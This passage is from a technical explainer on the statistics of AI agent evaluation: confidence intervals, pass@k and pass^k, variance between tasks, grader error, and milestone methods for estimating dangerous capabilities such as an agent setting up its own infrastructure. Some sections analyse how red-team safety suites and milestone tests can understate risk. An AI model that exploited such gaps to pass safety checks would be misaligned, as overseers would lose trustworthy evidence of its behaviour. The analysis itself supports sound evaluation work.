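The usual model treats each trial as the toss of a biased coin that lands on success with an unknown probability *p*, so the failure rate is 1 − *p*. The value of *p* varies by task. For example, a refund agent may nearly always cancel a simple booking correctly but often fail when the customer paid in three ways. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that *p* also depends on the agent and the grader, so a task that is hard for one agent can be easy for another.

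The model assumes that *p* stays the same from trial to trial and that one trial does not affect another. Starting each trial in a clean environment makes these assumptions more likely to hold, but doesn't guarantee it. If a service the agent needs is down for an afternoon, every trial run that afternoon will fail, and ten such failures provide little more evidence than one.

Evaluators disagree about how to count trials that were cut short by something outside the agent. Sediqin and colleagues remove any trial that ended because credit ran out or the sandbox died, because they want to measure how often the agent fails when everything around it works. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counts a timeout as a failure, because a customer would, and this gives the failure rate of the whole service. The choice can change the result a great deal. In one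 collection of 58 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent.

### What five, ten, thirty and a hundred trials can establish

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the natural estimate of its true success rate *p* is *c*/*n*. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval substitutes *c*/*n* for *p* in this formula and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the method works, 95 per cent of the intervals it produces will contain *p*. The table compares the textbook interval with a better one, the Wilson interval, for an agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of its trials.

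| Trials | Successes | Textbook interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) | Width of Wilson interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 44.9 to 115.1 | 37.6 to 96.4 | 59 |
| 10 | 8 | 55.2 to 104.8 | 49.0 to 94.3 | 45 |
| 30 | 24 | 65.7 to 94.3 | 62.7 to 90.5 | 28 |
| 100 | 80 | 72.2 to 87.8 | 71.1 to 86.7 | 16 |

The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for a success rate is unreliable when there are few trials. It can include impossible rates, such as 115 per cent, and it has zero width when every trial succeeds, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in results from a tool-use test with 20 questions. They then simulated 80,000 sets of results for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 results in a set, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

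The Wilson method calculates the standard error that each possible success rate would produce. It keeps the rates whose distance from the observed rate is no more than 1.96 times their own standard error. For example, eight successes in ten trials give an observed rate of 80 per cent. A true rate of 49 per cent has a standard error of 15.8 points over ten trials, and 1.96 times that is 31 points, the distance between 49 and 80 per cent. So 49 per cent is the lower limit.

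Other sound methods give similar intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage but is usually wider than necessary, runs from 44 to 97 per cent for the same result. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely gives 48 to 94 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. By any of these methods, this result from ten trials is consistent with an agent that fails half the time and with one that fails 6 per cent of the time. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials.

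### pass@k and pass^k

The success rate of a single trial is not always what a user needs to know. Someone who can try several times and keep the best result cares whether at least one attempt will succeed, and the probability of that is pass@k. An airline that handles the same kind of refund again and again cares whether the agent gets it right every time, which is pass^k. If the trials are independent,

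pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way to estimate pass@k, using programs that could be checked with tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench* because customer service has to be consistent.

Since *p* is unknown, evaluators estimate both quantities from *n* trials with *c* successes. They consider every group of *k* trials that they could pick from the *n*, and count the groups in which all the trials succeeded, or in which at least one did. Writing C(*n*,*k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the estimates for one task are

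pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten, and 56 of these groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because only two trials failed and every group of three therefore includes at least one success. Three future attempts could still all fail.

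A common shortcut is to calculate (*c*/*n*)^k, which here gives 0.8³, or 0.512. This estimate is too high on average because it can count the same success more than once. The probability that three different trials picked at random were all successful is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 0.467. The shortcut uses 8/10 for every draw, as if each trial were put back before the next one was picked.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the bias. The true chance of two successes is 0.25. The shortcut gives 0, 0.25 or 1 for zero, one or two successes, which occur with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so its average is 0.375. The correct estimator gives 0, 0 or 1 in the same cases, for an average of 0.25. For an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent, pass^3 is 0.512, but the shortcut would average 0.549 over many tests of ten trials. The shortcut gives the right answer when a test produces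 exactly eight successes, but its overestimates in tests with more successes outweigh its underestimates in tests with fewer.

For pass@k, however, Chen and colleagues found that the equivalent shortcut consistently underestimates. The bias is larger with fewer trials. Sediqin and colleagues run each task five times and use the shortcut to estimate the chance of consecutive passes. For four successes in five trials and *k* = 3, it gives 0.8³ = 0.512, while the unbiased formula gives 0.40.

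An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. For eight successes in ten trials, cubing the ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of 12 to 84 per cent for pass^3. Evaluators therefore usually average pass^k over many tasks. They also need at least *k* trials of each task, because the formula can't estimate pass^8 from five trials. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets *k* equal to the number of trials, which gives the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. This measure is easy to understand but doesn't change when an agent improves from one success in five trials to four, so the paper also compares the number of successes on each task.

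### What an average hides

An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task would get the same average benchmark score as one that always solves 80 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

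The airline could use the second agent safely if it knew which requests to keep away from it. The first agent might fail at any request, but trying again would nearly always help. Calculating 0.8⁵ from the average alone gives 0.33 for both agents, which is badly wrong for the second. The correct procedure is to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. For any agent with an average of 0.80, pass^5 lies between the two values in the table, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

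Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of trials on the shop tasks of *τ-bench*, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. GPT-4o must therefore have been quite dependable on some of the tasks, which its average success rate does not show. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured gaps of up to 24.9 points between pass@k and pass^k on coding tasks.

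Comparing the two measures can also show how an agent has improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks in five fields. Its average success rose by 4 to 15 points in every field, and its estimated pass^k rose too. But the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at *k* = 5 and had almost disappeared at *k* = 20. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. This is plausible because a task that the model solves even one time in five already has a pass@20 of 99 per cent, so pass@20 can rise noticeably only if the model starts to solve tasks it almost never solved before.

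### When pass@k and pass^k mislead

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, criticises pass@k as "exponentially forgiving" in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. He compares an agent with a twenty-sided die that succeeds on one face. The die fails 95 per cent of the time, but its pass@25 is 72 per cent and its pass@100 is 99.4 per cent. A developer can make almost any agent look good by choosing a large enough *k*. Brooker argues that people who ask an agent ten times and get one good result are not satisfied. He makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable check and no person waiting for the result.

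Brooker is right about the refund agent, because the airline can't send four wrong refunds before a correct one. But his exception covers important work, such as factoring large numbers, where multiplying the factors checks every answer. For such work, the relevant measures are pass@k and the cost of each attempt.

Pass@k assumes that somebody can pick out the successful attempt, so the quality of the check is crucial. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, and the check accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 5 per cent chance of producing an accepted correct answer and a 4.75 per cent chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts an answer, that answer will be wrong about half the time, even though pass@100 is 99.4 per cent.

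In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@k often gives unstable and misleading model rankings when there are few trials. They propose reporting a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success probability with its uncertainty. This addresses the noisy rankings, but a user who can retry still has to convert that probability into the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

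pass^k has the opposite weakness, because a large enough *k* makes any imperfect agent look hopeless. Suppose a thousand customers each bring one request. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time will mishandle about ten of them, and one that fails 5 per cent of the time about fifty. The airline would care about that difference, but pass^1000 is practically zero for both agents. The measure is more useful when one failure spoils the whole job, such as when an agent has to rebook five members of a family on the same flight. Even then, the five bookings must be about equally hard and fail independently for *p*⁵ to be right.

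Grading errors also build up as *k* grows. If a grader wrongly and independently fails 5 per cent of correct trials, an agent that never makes a mistake will have a measured pass^5 of only 77 per cent. But an agent that succeeds consistently for a bad reason does well on pass^k. The do-nothing agent keeps its 38 per cent on the original *τ-bench* airline tasks for any *k*, while GPT-4o's score can only fall as *k* increases. Pass^k also doesn't measure how bad a failure is, so an agent that hands a difficult customer to a colleague may get the same score as one that pays out money the airline doesn't owe.

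### The error in a benchmark score

Most published results are averages over many tasks. If an evaluator runs *N* trials of each of *M* tasks and averages the results, the score can be wrong because of luck in the trials or in the selection of tasks.

The trial results for a task with success probability *p* have variance *p*(1 − *p*). (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) Averaging *N* trials divides this by *N*, and averaging over *M* tasks divides it by *M* again. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so another set of *M* tasks would have a different true average. If the success probabilities have a variance of their own, the variance between tasks, then averaging over *M* randomly chosen tasks divides that by *M*. Adding the two parts gives

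variance of the score = (variance between tasks)/*M* + (mean within-task variance)/(*M* × *N*)

The mean within-task variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. Running more trials reduces only the error from this variance, not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this standard result to tests of language models.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of the tasks and 50 per cent of the time on the others. The average is 70 per cent. Every task's success rate lies 0.2 from this average, so the variance between tasks is 0.2², or 0.04. The within-task variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy tasks and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the hard ones, with a mean of 0.17. With 100 tasks and one trial each, the variance of the score is 0.04/100 + 0.17/100 = 0.0021. Its square root, the standard error, is 4.6 percentage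 points. The table shows the effect of running more trials of the same 100 tasks.

| Trials per task | Total trials | Standard error as an estimate for similar tasks (points) | Standard error as an estimate for these 100 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Running more trials cannot bring the standard error of the estimated failure rate on similar tasks below 2.0 points. If the estimate is only for these 100 tasks, task selection adds no variance, so only the second part of the variance remains, and it approaches zero as the number of trials grows.

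A common mistake is to treat 500 trials of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. This pooled formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points, which is too small for estimating the failure rate on similar tasks and too large for the rate on these 100. The formula is right only if all the tasks are equally hard. Pooling can understate the standard error by much more than in this example. When Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the runs gave 2.5. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they also give the correct decomposition and warn against pooling when estimating variances.

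When there are few tasks, a confidence interval is unreliable even if its standard error is correct. Bowyer and colleagues simulated results that came in groups of varying difficulty and found that textbook intervals were too narrow for small datasets, even after a correction for the grouping. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success probability. Repeated trials of one task form such a group, so this advice applies to benchmarks like *τ-bench*, which has only 50 airline tasks.

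### These tasks or tasks like them

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the tasks in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of tasks they represent. A benchmark score estimates both, but with different errors. When NIST tested models on a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

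Sometimes only the particular tasks matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of famous open problems and a driving test whose questions everyone can read beforehand. An airline may also keep a list of twenty requests that its agent once got wrong, and check that a new version handles them. But the airline needs the wider standard error if it wants to know how the agent will treat next month's customers.

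Even the wider standard error may be too small, because it assumes that the benchmark tasks are a random sample of the work of interest. Benchmark designers rarely sample this way; SWE-bench, for instance, draws on only 12 projects. In the example above, half of the tasks were easy and half hard, and the average success rate was 70 per cent. If nine out of ten real customers bring easy requests, the agent will succeed 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of the time. Running every task 10,000 times would measure the benchmark average almost exactly, but that average would still be 16 points below the success rate with real customers. If the airline knows its mix of requests, it can reweight the results to match. Otherwise, it needs a more representative set of tasks.

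Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. For example, an agent that understands a software project may pass every task drawn from it. Miller gives a correction for this, which raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

### More tasks or more trials

With a fixed number of trials, an evaluator can estimate the average failure rate on similar tasks more accurately by spreading the trials over more tasks. In the example above, running 100 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 2.7 points, while running 500 different tasks once each gives 2.05 points. The second part of the variance is the same in both designs because it depends only on the total number of trials, but the first part shrinks with each added task.

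Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that running 100 tasks with four trials each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running 10 tasks with 40 trials each. They assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. They call this ratio typical, although none of their reported results has a ratio as high as four. With the figures from the example above, where the variance within tasks is larger than the variance between them, the reduction is still 57 per cent. The advice to prefer more tasks is therefore sound over a wide range of conditions.

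But writing and checking a new task may cost far more than running an old one again. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of trials per task in that case:

*N* = √((cost of a task / cost of a trial) × (mean within-task variance / variance between tasks))

If creating a new task costs twenty times as much as running a trial, the best number of trials per task in the example is √(20 × 0.17/0.04), or about nine. If the evaluator already has more tasks than it can afford to run, using another task costs nothing extra, and running each selected task once is best for estimating the average failure rate.

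Repeated trials are also more valuable when comparing two agents on the same tasks. Suppose a second agent is exactly five points better on every task. If an evaluator compares the agents task by task, the choice of tasks adds no error to the estimated difference, and the only remaining error comes from chance variation between trials. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls from 5.6 points with one trial per task to 2.5 with five and 1.3 with twenty, and it approaches zero as more trials are added. If the evaluator instead treated the two averages as if they came from different tasks, the standard error with five trials would be calculated as 3.8 points.

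Wang examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the real difference between two models usually varies less from task to task than their results vary from run to run. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing or repetition. With both, a difference of 2 to 4 points was enough. Repetition is therefore a good way to find out which of two agents is better on tasks of the kind tested, but it does not remove the uncertainty about how often either of them fails.

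Only repeated trials can show how consistent an agent is on a task. With one trial per task, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing each task and an agent that always passes the same 80 per cent of tasks would both pass about 80 tasks in 100. A second trial would begin to separate them, because only the second agent would be certain to pass the same tasks again. Judging whether an agent is reliable on a particular task takes more than a few trials, however. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass five trials in a row 59 per cent of the time.

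### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* expresses how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = (variance between tasks) / (variance between tasks + mean within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation is 0 for an agent with the same success rate on every task and 1 for an agent that always gets the same result on any given task. For the agent with success rates of 90 and 50 per cent, it is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. NIST describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83 per cent. One set asked about small tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The table questions have the higher intraclass correlation because the models' success rates varied more from question to question and their results on each question were more consistent.

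For pass-or-fail results, the sum in the denominator equals the average score times one minus the average score. It follows that

pass^2 = (average score)² + variance between tasks

If two agents have the same average accuracy on the same tasks, the one with the higher intraclass correlation therefore also has the higher pass^2. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest using the correlation to choose between agents with similar accuracy, and it works for that purpose.

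Mustahsan and colleagues also describe an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as poor reliability and one of 0.75 or more as good. Those labels can be misleading. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on every task has a correlation of zero, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. They acknowledge that a low value may mean only that the tasks are too alike in difficulty, but they also say that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation improves too. If the agent from the example rose from 90 and 50 per cent to 99 per cent on every task, its correlation would fall from 0.19 to zero, even though the improvement was real.

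Mustahsan and colleagues' results show why the correlation is hard to interpret when accuracy changes. They ran two search agents 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The GPT-4o agent answered correctly 6.6 per cent of the time and had a correlation of 0.304. The GPT-5 agent answered correctly 44.2 per cent of the time and had a correlation of 0.629, which they interpret as greater consistency. But these figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results on a given question varied less because it nearly always failed.

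An evaluator can also raise the correlation without improving the agent, by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation between runs. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. The average remains 50 per cent, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the intraclass correlation rises from one third to 1. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so alters the model's behaviour and can shift the average. An airline whose agent runs at the normal setting needs to know how often the agent fails at that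 setting.

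## Statistical theory: showing that failures are rare

If the airline's refund agent passes every trial, its measured failure rate is zero, but its true failure rate may still be too high because an unreliable agent can pass a short test by luck. The trials can only give the airline a plausible upper limit on the true rate.

### The rule of three

Call the failure rate *f*. If the trials are independent, an agent passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *f*)^n. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Evaluators usually draw the line where a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

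(1 − *f*)^n = 0.05

Solving this for *f* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = −2.996. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (%) | Rule of three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 | 30 |
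| 30 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ten trials without a failure cannot rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time, because the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 25.9 per cent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this figure to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act alone after ten approved actions. The paper also warns that 25.9 per cent is not the chance that the next action fails. If every failure rate had been equally likely beforehand, that chance would be 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent.

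A test can still succeed after one failure, but it needs more trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one. The evaluator has to choose the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance. Taneja and Weber propose that, at a tolerated failure rate of 5 per cent, an agent should be allowed to act alone after 59 approved actions in a row, and that any rejection should return the count to zero. An agent that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time needs 392 reviewed actions on average to reach 59 in a row. They present this as a drawback of the rule, but restarting the count also undermines the 95 per cent confidence, because even an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time will eventually pass, after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average.

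### Safety suites that find no failures

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight suites that developers use to support claims that a language model is safe. The suites contain single prompts rather than agent tasks, and many of the prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. Kaur uses the term *false certification* for cases where a model that sometimes gives harmful answers gives none during a suite.

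If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts has a 73 per cent chance of producing no harmful answers. The chance is 59 per cent for a suite of 520 and 12 per cent for the largest of the eight, which has 2,100. Bringing this chance of false certification below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts. If the rate is one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. These figures are calculated from the suites' sizes and assumed rates of harm, so they do not show that any particular model is unsafe.

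A test with no failures is even weaker evidence of an improvement. Suppose a developer says that new training has cut the rate of harmful answers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Getting no harmful answers on 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

### How a small failure rate grows with use

The same formula gives the chance that a deployed agent completes a series of independent actions without a failure. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent per action, 1,000 actions bring five failures on average and a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one. A small failure rate per action can therefore make a failure almost certain over a month of work.

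An agent must fail less than once in about 19,500 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure. Demonstrating that rate takes about 58,400 trials without a failure, or about 58 for every action the agent will later perform. A company that expects its agent to perform a million actions can't run 58 trials for each one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to avoid such large tests by extrapolating from a small one. It estimates how likely each query in the small test is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the queries most likely to do so to predict the risk over many more. This works only if the test queries resemble the later ones and include enough extreme cases to reveal the trend.

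### Aircraft, trains and the limits of testing

Engineers of safety-critical systems often need much lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners, although the requirement excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. For a safety-critical processor in urban trains, the limit was 10⁻¹² per hour.

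The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses failures per demand for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shut-down system. Its lowest level requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands, and its highest fewer than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 trials without a failure to support the lowest level and 30,000 for the highest. An airline could run 30,000 simulated refunds, but nobody can test an aircraft computer for three billion hours.

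Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation. If we know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, we therefore need to have observed a billion already, which would take a thousand copies running in parallel more than a century.

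They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given mean time to failure rose from 22 to 70 times that mean as the work went on. A good record with earlier products doesn't help enough either. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it succeeds again is only 11/12.

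Using a second program to catch the first one's mistakes helps less than their separate failure rates suggest, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose two refund agents never fail on easy requests, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and each fails on 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each then fails on 1 per cent of all requests. Both would fail on one request in 10,000 if their failures were independent across all requests, but on one in 1,000 if they were independent only among the hard ones.

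Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method could validate such extreme reliability for complex software. They also point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons fail too. Similarly, not every agent has to meet an aviation standard. The airline should set its limit according to what a wrong refund costs and how often its staff make the same mistake.

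### When clean trials prove less than they seem to

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but variations of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* the correlation within it. For 300 trials in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 3.4 per cent. Kaur describes this as a rough approximation.

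Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The report does not give the number of harmful answers out of the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

Even perfectly independent trials provide no information about situations that the test leaves out. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known safety suites were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the finding does not show that the suites differ from actual attackers' requests.

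Human review can also make an agent's record look better than the agent is. Suppose airline staff approve each refund before it goes through, and the airline counts only the approved refunds. If the staff rejected the bad ones, the clean record is partly due to them and doesn't show how the agent would perform without them. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this problem in their proposal and know of no way to solve it from the record of approvals alone. The airline would learn more by fixing the number of proposed refunds in advance and counting every justified rejection as a failure.

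Testing many kinds of action separately also raises the chance that some will pass by luck. If an agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit for each of 100 kinds, and the airline runs one test of each at 95 per cent confidence, about five will pass.

### Grader error when failures are rare

All these calculations assume a perfect grader. Suppose the refund agent truly fails 1 per cent of the time. The grader fails 5 per cent of the correct trials and passes 10 per cent of the incorrect ones, which are smaller errors than some of the audits found. The measured failure rate is then

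0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0585

or about 5.9 per cent. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of this figure is 0.74 points, and with 100,000 it is 0.07. The larger test gives a narrow interval around 5.9 per cent that confidently excludes the true value of 1 per cent.

Most of the measured failures are false. In 10,000 trials, the grader would mark 585 as failures, of which only 90 are real. The measured rate also barely changes when the true failure rate does. If the true rate doubled to 2 per cent, the measured rate would rise only from 5.9 to 6.7 per cent.

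By contrast, a grader that produces only false passes makes failures look rarer than they are. If it misses half of the failures and reports none in 300 trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

### Correcting the measured rate from an audited sample

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

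true failure rate = (measured failure rate − false-fail rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

Here the false-fail rate is the share of correct trials that the grader marks as failed, and the false-pass rate is the share of incorrect trials that it marks as passed. In the example, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.01, which is the true failure rate of 1 per cent.

The correction is least useful when failures are rare. Suppose experts audit a sample that contains 200 correct trials, and the grader had marked 10 of them as failures. The false-fail rate is then 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. The corrected failure rate is 3.6 per cent at the lower limit and negative at the upper limit. Grading more trials automatically does not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the audited sample.

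To estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point this way, experts would have to grade about 10,000 trials. If they ignored the automatic grader and counted failures in a random sample, they would need only about 1,500. The grader is more useful when failures are common. At a true failure rate of 40 per cent, experts would have to grade about 60 per cent fewer trials with the same correction than without it.

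For a rare failure, experts could instead check every trial that the grader marks as a failure. They would find the 90 real failures among the 585, but miss the 10 that the grader passed. Finding those 10 among the 9,415 passes is again a search for a rare event. If experts checked 300 of the passes and found no failures, up to 1 per cent of the passes, or 94 trials, could still be failures.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets a pass mark that allows for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. Suppose the airline wants to show that the agent fails less than 2 per cent of the time. If it knew the grader's error rates exactly, it would need a measured failure rate clearly below 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7 per cent. If it estimated them from 200 correct and 50 incorrect trials, the paper's formula would lower the pass mark to about 4.2 per cent, even with 10,000 automatically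 graded trials. Even an agent that never failed would have a measured failure rate of about 5 per cent because of the grader's false fails, so the airline probably couldn't certify it.

The correction can also make a result worse. Its denominator, Youden's *J*, is 0.85 in the example but close to zero for a grader that can hardly distinguish success from failure. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators audit a grader on one model's answers and apply the result to another's. On biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second, and sharing the audit between them made the weaker model appear clearly better.

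### Splitting a rare event into milestones

Plain repetition is slow because nearly every trial ends the same way. Researchers have tried to avoid this when testing for dangerous abilities, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, where the rare event is a success. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing such a task into ordered milestones, starting the agent from a prepared state before each one, and multiplying the success rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones one time in ten, plain repetition would take 10,000 trials on average to produce one success at the whole task, whereas 100 trials at each milestone would produce about ten successes at each.

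*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. The measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent interval for one task when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order, and for seven tasks when only the final answer mattered. In the second case, the estimates were consistently too low because agents had found routes that the milestones did not include.

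An estimate that is too low makes an agent look safer than it is, whether it measures a dangerous ability or how often the agent fails. A refund agent might pay the wrong customer because it misread a date, overlooked missing insurance or gave in to pressure. A chain of milestones that covered only the misread date would leave out failures with the other causes.

Højmark and colleagues found a worse bias in another method from Phuong and colleagues, called *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and an expert checks them from most to least probable and picks the first that would help. To estimate the chance that the agent would have succeeded alone, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) each time the expert picks proposal number *i*. This halves the estimate at every step even when the expert accepts the first proposal, so an agent that needed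 no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of one in 1,024. The estimates showed little correlation with the real success rates.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues found that what failing every attempt at the milestones proves about an agent that can keep trying depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. They considered a task with four milestones where an agent had failed all ten attempts at each, and required 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of ever completing the task was at most 1 per cent.

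If every failure sends the agent back to the start, a formula shows that the record covers up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10 attempts. The forty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8 per cent at each milestone. At that rate, an agent that loses its progress would rarely get the four successes in a row that it needs, but an agent that keeps its progress needs only four in total.

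Phuong and colleagues published the ten failures at each milestone for two Gemini models. The new limits apply to those models only if the agent has no other route to the goal and its chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than from the prepared state. The test did not check these assumptions, and Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt both. The calculation can also be wrong if the same cause affects more than one milestone. If an agent passes two milestones 10 per cent of the time each, and always passes or fails both together, it completes the task 10 per cent of the time, not 1 per cent.

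### Other ways to save trials

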